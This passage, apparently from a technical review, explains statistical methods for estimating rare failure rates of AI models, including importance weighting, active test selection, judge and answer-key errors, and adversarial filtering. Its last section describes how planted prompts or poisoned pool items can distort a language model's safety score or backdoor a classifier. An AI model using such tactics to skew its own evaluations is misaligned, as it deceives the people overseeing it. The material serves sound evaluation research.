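The gain of 156 is exceptional; no other combination of model and problem reached 20. Taking a majority vote removes most of the one-off mistakes and leaves the failures that recur on particular inputs. On the fruit problem, the last few scattered failures probably had weights large enough to cancel most of the benefit until the vote of 16 removed them. But most users ask a question once, and the failure rate of a single answer is higher and harder to target.

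The gains also come from favourable conditions. Kim and colleagues counted a gain only at settings where 98 to 100 per cent of repeated confidence intervals contained a known reference rate. Evaluators normally have no reference rate, so they can't tell which settings would pass this check.

The targeted draws also did not measure a failure rate as low as the five-nines rate of 0.001 per cent. The lowest rate above zero was 0.017 per cent, 17 times as high. Kim and colleagues left out nine combinations of model and problem because there were no failures to learn from. For these, they give an upper limit of 0.00053 per cent, the standard limit for a million uniform draws without a failure.

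The method can't concentrate its draws until it has found a failure. If one test in 100,000 fails, a first batch of 10,000 tests has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure. If a weaker model fails on similar inputs, its failures could provide a starting point, as they did for the humanoid.

### The defensive mixture

Both methods can go badly wrong if they almost never draw an input that does fail. Kim and colleagues guard against this with a defensive mixture. They draw most inputs from the learned distribution q and the rest evenly. If the even share is 10 per cent, an input with probability p under even sampling has the weight

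p/(0.9q + 0.1p) ≤ 10.

The limit holds even if q is zero, because the uniform draws alone give the input a tenth of its normal chance of selection. Making 30 per cent of draws uniform limits the weights to 3.3, and making 50 per cent uniform limits them to 2. The minimum probabilities in active testing also limit the weights.

The protection reduces the gain only slightly when the learned distribution is good. With 10 per cent even draws, no weight is more than 1.11 times what it would have been without them. Raising the even share from 10 to 50 per cent lowered the gain only from 16 to 14 for Qwen on the fish problem, but from 156 to 83 for Gemini on the fruit problem.

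Capping the weights does not guarantee that the method beats even sampling. If every failure lies outside the region that q favours, the evaluator can find one only through the even draws. If those make up 10 per cent of all draws, the evaluator would need about ten times as many tests as with even sampling.

### One prompt or many

A failure rate over many prompts differs from the probability of a bad response to one prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated this probability for 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one to 74 per cent when it answered each request 10,000 times.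 To reduce the number of samples needed, the team altered the model's internal activations to make it comply more often, then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples, although the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. The method needs access to the model's weights, and each estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in a million, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 19 per cent. An evaluator who wants a failure rate therefore still has to sample prompts and average the probabilities across them.

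### When the estimate looks precise and is too low

Suppose a model fails on 10 in every 100,000 inputs. Half of these failures come from a risky group that makes up 0.1 per cent of inputs. The model fails on 5 per cent of the inputs in this group. The other half are scattered among inputs that the predictor rates safe. The evaluator makes 5,000 runs, drawing 90 per cent of the inputs from the risky group and 10 per cent uniformly at random from all inputs.

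The risky group should produce about 225 failures, each with a tiny weight. The other inputs get about 500 runs, which produce 0.025 failures on average. In 97.5 per cent of such tests, the evaluator sees no failure outside the risky group. The evaluator then reports a rate of about 5 in 100,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 5.6, although the true rate is almost twice the upper limit of that interval.

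In the remaining 2.5 per cent of tests, a failure with a weight of 10 appears and raises the estimate to about 205 in 100,000. The estimates are still right on average, but hardly any are close to the true failure rate.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They expect their predictor to overestimate risk more often than it underestimates it, because it learned from weaker agents. For the humanoid, they also designed it to give higher predictions for situations unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random result if it contains at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, but it would not help in the example. Another 5,000 random runs would produce 0.5 failures on average, so the evaluator would still use the estimate that is too low.

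Common measures of accuracy can hide the problem too. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of three in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimators of how often a random input makes a particular word fragment a small language model's top prediction. Two methods that used importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest events. A third method tended to overestimate. It was no better than a less biased method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but it did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Evaluators therefore need to decide which error is worse before they choose an estimator.

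### What the diagnostics catch

The simplest check is the average importance weight over all runs, which should be close to 1. If the evaluator in the example had drawn only from the risky group, the average would have been 0.001, showing that the test had left out 99.9 per cent of inputs. However, the check measures coverage of inputs, not of failures, so with the defensive mixture the average is about 1 even when the evaluator has sampled none of the scattered failures.

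Effective sample size is another common check. It is the number of equally weighted results that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σw)²/Σw².

A low effective sample size shows that a few heavy weights dominate the estimate. But a high one can mislead, because the formula leaves out failures that the search did not find. The 225 failures from the risky group all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is the full 225.

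*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model would continue a children's story with toxic text, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. The method generates many responses at once, copies the partial responses that seem most likely to become toxic and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to match. A version that grouped the partial responses at random had the highest effective sample size in the comparison, 4,085 against about 750 for the others, but it estimated the rate as zero in 91.2 per cent of runs.

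Repeating the whole estimate would expose that version, because its few non-zero results would differ greatly from the zeros. Repetition works less well when the predictor consistently misses the same kinds of failure. In the example, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 20 repeated tests would all agree on 5 in 100,000. Repeating the test with a different kind of predictor is more informative, since it may miss different kinds of failure.

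An evaluator can also change the definition of failure and check whether the estimate is still accurate. Liu, Didier and colleagues did this on another story by lowering the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Two methods that had learned to produce the most toxic responses gave estimates within 8 per cent of the original rate, but when the team reused their samples for the wider definition, the estimates were about 60 per cent too low. This test requires a reference rate or a fresh sample, and it only reveals missed failures that are similar to those already known.

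Only the even draws in a defensive mixture give a limit on the failure rate that does not depend on the predictor. In the example, about 500 even draws outside the risky group find no failures, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate there is below about 600 in 100,000. The evaluator could report that limit next to the estimate of 5 in 100,000 for the known risky group. Lowering the limit to 10 in 100,000 would take about 30,000 even draws without a failure, as many as random testing would have needed.

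## What happens when the pool is biased

Importance weights correct for how the evaluator drew items from the pool, but not for faults in the pool itself. The pool may contain a different mix of prompts from real use. It may include items that the acquisition function scores highly even though they aren't useful. The answer key or the judge may also be wrong most often on the items most likely to be selected. These faults have different causes, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

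### The pool differs from real use

In the 1,000-prompt example, 10 per cent of the pool is risky and the failure rate is 5.9 per cent. If only 1 per cent of real prompts are risky, and the model fails on each kind as often as it does in the pool, the failure rate in use is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149,

or about 1.5 per cent. A perfectly corrected estimate still returns 5.9 per cent, because that is the pool's rate. Liu and colleagues make this explicit by defining the target as the average loss over a fixed pool and asking only that the estimate be unbiased for that pool. They assume that the pool came from the distribution of interest, which is often untrue of prompts that a red team collected because they looked dangerous.

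Better selection makes a biased estimate look more certain, because it narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. With 100 evenly drawn runs, a typical 95 per cent interval extends from 1.3 to 10.5 per cent, which just includes the true rate in use. With Neyman allocation, the interval extends from 3.2 to 8.6 per cent and excludes the true rate.

The wrong mix of prompts can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model fails on 20 per cent of risky prompts and 3 per cent of easy ones. Its failure rate on the pool is 4.7 per cent, which is lower than the first model's, so it looks safer. But its failure rate in use is 3.2 per cent, more than twice the first model's.

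Research on training is more reassuring, but it ranks selection methods rather than models. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) compared methods on the task of marking defects in images. When only 5 per cent of the test data was defective, selection by entropy lost up to 20 per cent of its F-score if half the pool was defective, and up to 52 per cent if the whole pool was. The other selection methods lost about as much, so the ranking stayed the same. Some of this loss occurs because the F-score falls when defects are rarer, even if the classifier's error rates don't change. For example, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of defects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound items has an F-score of 0.94 when half the items are defective and 0.79 when 5 per cent are.

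### What reweighting requires

To estimate the rate in use, the evaluator multiplies each importance weight by a second ratio:

u(x) = share of prompts like x in real use / share of prompts like x in the pool.

The ratio is 0.1 for risky prompts and 1.1 for easy ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same calculation for deployed models whose recent results nobody has labelled. The calculation requires the ratio for every kind of input and assumes that the link from input to outcome has not changed.

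An evaluator can estimate the ratio for a few broad groups of texts, though not for every possible text. By sorting 1,000 real prompts into risky and easy, without running the model on any of them, the evaluator could estimate the risky share with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. An error of that size would change the estimated failure rate by only 0.15 percentage points.

The assumption about outcomes is harder to check. A new defence can break it, as happened with the outdated attack rankings. It can also fail when prompts in the same group differ between the pool and real use, for example if a red team writes more skilful risky prompts than ordinary users do. Errors in the failure rate for easy prompts matter more here, because easy prompts make up 99 per cent of use. If real easy prompts cause failures 2 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, the overall failure rate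 in use is 2.5 per cent. If real risky prompts cause failures 20 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, the overall rate is 1.2 per cent.

It also helps to choose the distribution of interest before drawing any items. Reweighting the 36 risky and 64 easy runs gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the rate in use, the same as 100 random prompts from real use, so the benefit of active selection is lost. The best split for this target is about 5 risky and 95 easy runs, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points.

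Weighting can't correct for kinds of prompt that the pool lacks, because there are no results to weight. Suppose 2 per cent of real prompts are of a kind missing from the pool, such as long conversations with uploaded files, and failures on the other prompts amount to 1.5 per cent of all real prompts. The model might fail on none of the missing kind or all of them, so its overall failure rate in use could be anything from 1.5 to 3.5 per cent. The only way to narrow this range is to add such prompts to the pool and run some.

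### Why a larger pool can make BALD worse

BALD can select poor items even when the pool comes from the right distribution, because its formula has no term for how common an input is. An odd item gets a high score if the surrogate's predictions for it vary across plausible parameter settings, and they tend to vary most for inputs unlike anything tested so far.

Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, point out that adding items to a pool can only increase the number of extreme ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is garbled text, a pool of 1,000 contains about one such prompt, which would take up at most one place in a selection of 50. A pool of 100,000 contains about 100, enough to fill the selection twice over. A random sample of 50 from either pool would have only a 5 per cent chance of including any.

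Bickford Smith and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with two-dimensional inputs and a budget of 50 labels. The pool and the test data came from the same distribution. The classifier trained on items selected with BALD became less accurate as the pool grew, and with a pool of 100,000 items it did far worse than one trained on randomly selected items.

Both papers propose choosing items by expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, an idea that goes back to work by MacKay in 1992. EPIG measures how much an item's result should reduce uncertainty about the outcomes on inputs that matter:

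EPIG(x) = E_x* [ H[y* | x*] − E_y H[y* | x*, x, y] ].

Here x is the candidate item and y is its result, and x* is a random input from the distribution of interest and y* is its outcome. A result that gives the evaluator a lot of information about the surrogate but none about typical inputs scores zero.

For example, suppose a surrogate gives uncertain predictions about whether the model under test can handle garbled text and, unrelatedly, about whether it is cautious or permissive with ordinary requests. One in 1,000 real prompts is garbled, and the rest resemble the ordinary candidate.

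| Candidate | Possible failure probabilities | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled prompt | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.0005 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.02 or 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

BALD favours the garbled prompt by a factor of six, and EPIG favours the ordinary one by a factor of twenty.

EPIG needs samples of x*, but nobody has to run or grade them. An evaluator could therefore use private user prompts to guide selection without showing the responses to a grader. An evaluator who knows only the share of each class can resample the pool to match, using the surrogate to guess each item's class. In one of Bickford Smith and colleagues' tests, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat BALD by a wide margin, and it still did well when the samples of x* came from the pool itself. EPIG takes more computation than BALD because the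 evaluator has to repeat the calculation for each sampled x*.

These results all concern training, but they should carry over to tests that take the score from a surrogate's predictions, because the surrogate is itself a model being trained and x* can be a prompt from real use. They matter less for weighted random draws, where an odd prompt with too high a chance of selection wastes runs but doesn't bias the score. The evaluator can reduce the waste by multiplying each item's selection probability by u(x).

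### Collective outliers

Some items get selected because their results never improve the surrogate. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna et al., 2021) tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. None consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded how much confidence a model placed in each correct answer as its training progressed. On 25 to 30 per cent of the examples, confidence started low and stayed low. Most of these examples were labelled correctly. In samples of 100 from each of two datasets, every example belonged to a recognisable group, such as questions that required reading text in the image, or questions with several acceptable answers. The researchers call such groups collective outliers. The active methods picked them early and in large numbers, because the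 model remained uncertain about them however many it saw. After the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active selection needed a half to a third as many labels as random selection.

This explains the problem but doesn't solve it, because finding the outliers required training on the whole labelled pool. The newest of the five models dates from 2019, and current models can read text in images. The same problem can still occur wherever the surrogate can't learn a large group of items.

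In testing, though, failures on collective outliers still count towards the score, so the evaluator can't leave them out. With weighted draws, extra runs on these outliers may even be worthwhile, since unpredictable outcomes contribute the most variance to the score. The training result applies more directly when the evaluator always runs the top-scoring item. A group of 300 unpredictable prompts in a pool of 1,000 could then use up a budget of 100 runs, and the surrogate would have to predict outcomes for the other 700 without any results from them.

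### Groups that selection overlooks

Selection can also neglect items that matter. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies subpopulation shift, in which the groups in the pool stay the same but their proportions change when the model is used. In one of its datasets, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. A classifier that relies on the background is confidently wrong about a water bird on land, so uncertainty sampling skips such images, as it would the white dogs in the earlier work on confident errors.

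Their method uses metadata, such as the region or hospital that an image came from. It averages the uncertainty over each source and labels items from the sources with the highest averages. A source with many unusual items tends to stand out, even though a single confident error stays hidden. On coloured digits, with a tenth of the pool in the minority group, the version that always chose the most uncertain source needed about 106 labels to reach 70 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Drawing equally from every source took 360 labels, choosing single items by entropy took 736, and random selection never reached that accuracy. On cancer images from five hospitals, their method needed 66 labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy at the worst hospital, compared with 322 for the best existing method.

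The advantage shrank as the researchers mixed the groups within each source. The uncertainty score is the part of total entropy that BALD subtracts, so a source full of blurred images might rank highly even if it contains nothing new.

An evaluator could treat languages, products or collection dates as sources. This should help a surrogate learn about neglected groups and help a search find failures in them. A score for the whole pool would still need weights to correct for sampling those groups more heavily.

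### Wrong labels on hard items

Items that are hard to predict are often hard to grade. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, separates two ways this could hurt active learning. Uncertainty sampling may collect more wrong labels than random sampling (exposure), and wrong labels near the boundary between two classes may do more damage than the same number elsewhere (location).

Uy trained simple classifiers on three public datasets (breast tumours, banknotes and telescope readings) and flipped up to 30 per cent of the labels on average. In one condition, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In another, the chance rose with the item's difficulty, up to 45 per cent. With an average error rate of 10 per cent and an average difficulty of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Uy's formula gives the easiest items a 2 per cent chance of a wrong label and the hardest more than 40 per cent. A third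 condition again gave every label the same chance of being wrong, but set that chance to the average share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling had collected by the end, so any remaining difference would suggest that it mattered which items were mislabelled.

Errors on hard items reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about one point more than evenly spread errors did, but only on the tumour data. Uy found no reliable extra harm from location, and two comparisons on the telescope data went significantly the other way. Averaged over the budgets, uncertainty sampling never did worse than random sampling. The evidence for harm from exposure is therefore limited to one dataset with simulated errors. Separating the two is still useful because the remedy for exposure is to grade the selected items more than once, while the remedy for location would be a different selection rule.

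Wrong labels do more harm in testing than in training, because a classifier can average some of them out, whereas each wrong verdict in a test enters the score directly. Suppose a judge misses 10 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. The measured failure rate of the 1,000-prompt pool then rises from 5.9 to 7.2 per cent. The estimate for real use rises further, from 1.5 to 3.3 per cent, because harmless responses are more common there. Weighting can't remove these errors. Among the 64 runs on easy prompts, the evaluator should expect 1.3 false alarms and 0.6 correctly flagged failures, and each of these gets the larger weight.

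### Judges disagree most on borderline responses

Real judges may do much worse than this on the responses a red team collects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Some attacks produced garbled outputs, different models wrote in styles unfamiliar to the judges, and harm was hard to recognise on topics such as propaganda.

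The judges may do better on the full set of responses, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved effort but left out most of the obvious refusals. A search for failures also collects flagged responses, though, so the result may still describe fairly well what a red team would end up with.

More attempts produce more false alarms. One of the attacks tries each request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would flag about ten out of 10,000 harmless responses.

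The paper suggests multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. After active selection, the evaluator has to weight the precision too. Because the 100 runs in the example above over-represent risky prompts, about 91 per cent of their flags are correct, compared with 74 per cent for the whole pool. Even with the right precision, the correction gives 5.3 per cent instead of 5.9, because it ignores the failures that the judge missed.

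The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the same instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had it grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, DeepSeek V3's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment measures disagreement between the versions and can't show which wording was right.

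The disagreement was mostly about copyright requests, whose rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it can shift the overall rate by about 10 points. If an active rule used half of its runs on copyright because the verdicts there were hard to predict, the unweighted average could shift by about 20 points. Weighting would reduce that shift only to about 10 points.

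### Finding faulty questions

Benchmarks with fixed answers have a similar problem, because most of a strong model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If 30 questions in a pool of 1,000 have a wrong answer marked as correct, and a model answers 98 per cent of the others correctly, testing the model on the whole pool finds about 19 real failures and up to 30 false ones.

Item response theory can expose many faulty questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from the assumption behind any average score, that the questions measure one ability. If so, models that do well overall should tend to do better on each question. The method flags any question on which they do worse, and an expert checks it. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84 per cent of the flagged questions. Revising one mathematics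 benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. However, a sound question that requires an unusual skill can also break the assumption, so a flag alone doesn't justify deleting a question.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add a fourth parameter to separate faulty questions from hard ones. In their model, the chance of matching the answer key is

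p = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where c is the chance for a very weak model and d is the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. On a hard but sound question, d is close to 1 and only the strongest models succeed. On a question with a wrong key, stronger models become less likely to match it. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag those that the second version fits better.

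When answers from 114 models were used to rank about 21,000 questions by how suspicious their labels looked, 95 per cent of the top 200 turned out to be mislabelled. GPT-5.4 set the reference labels after weighing the judgements of several strong models, so the 95 per cent figure partly measures agreement between models. The faults included mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older benchmarks and questions with no single best answer.

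Both methods need many models' answers to the same questions, which a new pool of red-team prompts won't have. They also work best before selection starts. Adaptive tests that favour highly discriminating questions already tend to avoid faulty ones, but a search for failures preferentially selects them.

### Remedies and what they cost

If the evaluator divides the pool into strata by topic, language or source and reports a rate for each, readers can weight the rates to match whatever mix they care about. Separate rates also keep a contested category such as copyright from affecting the results for the others. But each stratum needs its own runs, and keeping the standard error to at most 5 percentage points in each of ten strata could take 1,000 runs.

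Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen prompts guards against a misleading surrogate, with almost no loss of precision in the example. If 20 of the 100 prompts run are drawn uniformly at random from the pool, the standard error stays at 1.4 points. Drawing those 20 from real use instead would also test whether the pool's mix of prompts matches real use, but they would no longer contribute to the pool's estimate, and its standard error would rise to 1.6 points. Twenty prompts are also too few to reveal most gaps in the pool. The evaluator needs about 150 prompts from real use for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a kind that makes up 2 per cent of use, but only has to read them, not run them.

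Regrading can reduce labelling errors. If three graders each make errors 10 per cent of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. On borderline items their errors are unlikely to be independent, and if the definition of harm is unclear, adding graders won't resolve the ambiguity. The evaluator can also carefully regrade a random subset, subtract the judge's verdicts from the new grades, and add the average difference, weighted for selection, to the judge's estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to predictions.

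Regrading only the failures biases the score downward, because it removes false alarms but leaves the misses. With the judge that misses 10 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, regrading the 18 or so flagged responses lowers the estimate from 7.2 to 5.3 per cent on average, below the true 5.9. Also regrading the 19 or so responses to risky prompts that passed raises it to 5.8. Removing the remaining error of 0.1 points would require regrading the other 62 responses.

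## What happens when selection is adversarial

Selection becomes adversarial when someone deliberately uses the choice of items to disadvantage a model or mislead the evaluator. An evaluator may keep only the questions that one model fails, which can be unfair to related models. An outsider may plant items in the pool that the acquisition function is likely to pick. A developer may work out which items will come up and fix the model's behavior only on those. Random selection gives some protection in each case, but it has drawbacks.

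### Keeping only the questions that a model fails

Benchmark developers often remove easy questions because strong models all score near the maximum on them. In adversarial filtering, they use a model to identify the easy questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the effects of this method with 18 language models and four datasets. MNLI and SNLI contain questions about how one sentence relates to another, and the other two datasets contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

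Phang and colleagues used AFLite, a filter that works in rounds. In each round, it trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a training set, representing each question by the features that the filter model computes for it. It removes an evaluation question if enough of these classifiers answer it correctly, and it stops when few questions are left to remove. They ran AFLite with each of the 18 models as the filter model, then scored all 18 on the questions that remained.

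Filtering with stronger models left harder questions. Most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45 per cent after the strongest model filtered it. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI.

Noise probably explains much of this instability. After filtering with strong models, scores on MNLI and SNLI lay between about 35 and 45 per cent, so a few answers could change a model's rank. Even on the full MNLI set, 16 of the 18 models had been within ten points of one another. Filtering made these models harder to rank partly because it left fewer questions, and partly because a score near 40 per cent is noisier than one near 87. With a tenth as many questions and a score of 40 rather than 87 per cent, the standard error would be about 4.6 times as large.

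Close scores make rankings unreliable on unfiltered benchmarks too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models as judges. On one benchmark, all their scores fell within 13.5 points, with an average gap of 0.6 points between adjacent models, and a model's rank there was a poor guide to its rank elsewhere. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that, after accounting for sampling error, the leading group contained more than one model on 12 of 14 benchmarks. It recommends using more tasks, whereas filtering leaves fewer.

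Phang and colleagues found that when the filter and the model under test came from the same pretrained model, nearly all models fell several places in the ranking and none rose. Noise alone would have moved some of them up. The researchers had trained the two copies separately for the task, so the shared weaknesses must have come from the original pretraining.

A small example shows how this can mislead. Models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail the same 120 questions, and each fails another 80 that the other answers correctly. Model C, A's successor, fails only 150 questions, 130 of which A also fails. The evaluator keeps the 200 questions that A fails.

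| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 200 that A fails | Score on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the filter | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| B, unrelated to A | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| C, successor to A | 85% | 35% | 97.5% |

A and B are equally good, but their scores on the filtered set differ by 40 points. Few evaluators would take A's zero seriously, since the filter guarantees it. The result for C is more dangerous because C was not used in the filtering, but it still ranks below B, which is five points worse.

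The evaluator can avoid this and still favour hard questions. If half the budget goes to the 200 questions that A fails and half to the other 800, weighting the two groups by their shares of the pool gives expected scores of 80, 80 and 85 per cent. This weighting also restores the high scores that filtering was meant to lower.

The bias may be smaller when several models do the filtering. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Jailbreak Distillation without one family of development models, they found no evidence of significant bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese, used five model families to filter its conversations and sets out a different check, which compares 15 models from those families with three from outside. According to the paper, using the same families for filtering and testing could raise their safety scores, the opposite of the penalty in Phang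 and colleagues' tests. A gap between the two groups could also mean that one is safer, so rebuilding the benchmark without one family is a cleaner test.

### Wrong answers survive the filter

Filtering also concentrates faulty questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong answer keys, suppose the filter model answers 80 per cent of the sound questions correctly and matches none of the wrong keys. Faulty questions then make up 13 per cent of the filtered set, or 38 per cent if the model answers 95 per cent of the sound questions correctly.

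In MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each question, Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filter, the less those people had agreed on the questions it kept. Some of these questions may be mislabelled, but others may be truly hard or ambiguous. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filter models to treat individual models more fairly, but they don't expect this to solve the problem of disputed labels, since it arose with every filter they tried.

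More recent evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions whose creators removed questions that leading models could already answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. The reviewers had picked text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the share of faulty answers could differ in the rest of the benchmark.

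*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a corrected version of the whole exam. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on it than on the original. On items where the question or the answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. These figures don't show how many of the errors the filter was responsible for, because working that out would also require knowing the error rate among the rejected questions.

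A random sample from the unfiltered pool favours no model family and includes faulty questions only in proportion to their share of the pool, but it separates strong models poorly. If two models answer 98 and 97 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, the evaluator needs about 1,900 questions before the gap is as large as its 95 per cent margin of error.

### Planting items in the pool

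Anyone who can add to a pool can try to influence which items the evaluator runs. Outsiders can do this if the pool includes public submissions, web text or users' conversations. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a review of attacks on classifiers, defines data poisoning to include inserting samples into test sets as well as training sets. But the main experiments on fooling an acquisition function concern training.

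Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 6s. The classifier started with ten labelled images and chose more from a pool of 190. Before each choice, an attacker who knew the classifier and its data added to the pool an image exactly on the boundary between the two classes, chosen to teach the classifier as little as possible. Some of these images looked like one digit on top of the other.

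Strict uncertainty sampling picked the planted image every time. It was the best strategy without the attack and the worst with it, even though the planted images received reasonable labels. On an easier task with two-dimensional data, the attack only delayed learning.

Miller and colleagues' defence was a mixed strategy. With probability p, the learner chose the item with the highest expected benefit to the classifier, and otherwise it chose the most uncertain item. Under attack, the mixture performed better as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the attack, all the mixtures did about equally well, so the protection sacrificed very little performance. Purely random selection also did well under attack, but it did poorly without one. Mixing random choices with uncertainty sampling should also help, since a planted item has no special advantage in a random draw.

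*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ALA, an attack on image classifiers. The attacker plants correctly labelled images in the pool that carry a faint pattern and are altered to make the classifier uncertain about them. If enough of them are selected for training, the classifier learns to give any image with that pattern the label the attacker wants. With 0.5 to 1.0 per cent of the pool poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 94 per cent of the time.

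That maximum is far from typical. The following results are from one setting with 0.5 per cent of the pool poisoned and a budget of 10 per cent.

| Selection rule | Planted images selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

With entropy selection, planted images made up about 4.5 per cent of the labelled images, nine times their share of the pool. Forcing all of them into the first round gave a success rate of 46.0 per cent, so better selection could have improved the attack only slightly. Zhi and colleagues tried two patterns, and one was much less effective than the other.

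The attacker also needed access to the classifier. When Zhi and colleagues designed the images for one model and used them against another, the selection rate fell to about the random level, because different models are uncertain about different images.

### What planted items could do to a score

Zhi and colleagues warn that test-case selection could have the same weakness. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants items in a pool to distort a language model's evaluation. Related work on classifiers includes *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019), which describes adding as many altered images as real ones to a test pool to see whether selection rules still pick out the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. But those alterations were aimed at the classifier, not at the selection rule.

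How much an attacker can distort a score depends on how the evaluator calculates it. Suppose an attacker adds five prompts to the 1,000-prompt pool, where the failure rate is 5.9 per cent, and the model under test fails on all five. The rate in the enlarged pool is 64/1,005, or 6.4 per cent. A random sample of 100 therefore overstates the original rate by only about half a percentage point on average, however the attacker designed the prompts, because it contains an average of about half a planted prompt.

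An evaluator who always runs the top-scoring prompts may run all five. Those five prompts can account for 5 percentage points of a plain average over 100 runs.

With weighted random draws, the expected score is still 6.4 per cent, so an attacker gains little by making a prompt attractive to the acquisition function. Making the planted prompts look safe would do more harm. If the surrogate gives each one a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator draws in proportion to √p, the chance of drawing at least one in 100 draws is 3 per cent. Each one drawn adds about 16 points to the estimate, and in the other 97 per cent of tests the evaluator finds none of the planted failures. Setting a minimum selection probability of one-fifth of the uniform probability would limit that increase to 5 points.

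The damage could be greatest if the score comes from a surrogate's predictions. The five prompts might closely resemble 300 ordinary prompts on which the model fails 1 per cent of the time. If the five failures raise the surrogate's predicted failure rate for all 300 to 20 per cent, it predicts 57 too many failures, and the estimate for the original pool rises from 5.9 to 11.6 per cent. An attacker who wants the model to look safe could instead plant harmless prompts among the risky ones. If these lowered the predicted failure rate for the 100 risky prompts from 50 to 25 per cent, the estimate would fall to 3.4 per cent.

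Planted prompts can waste runs in a search for failures, even though such a search has no score to distort. Fifty harmless prompts that look like successful jailbreaks could use up half of 100 runs if the surrogate doesn't learn from the first few. Learning from them could also steer the search away from that part of the pool, so that it misses real failures there.

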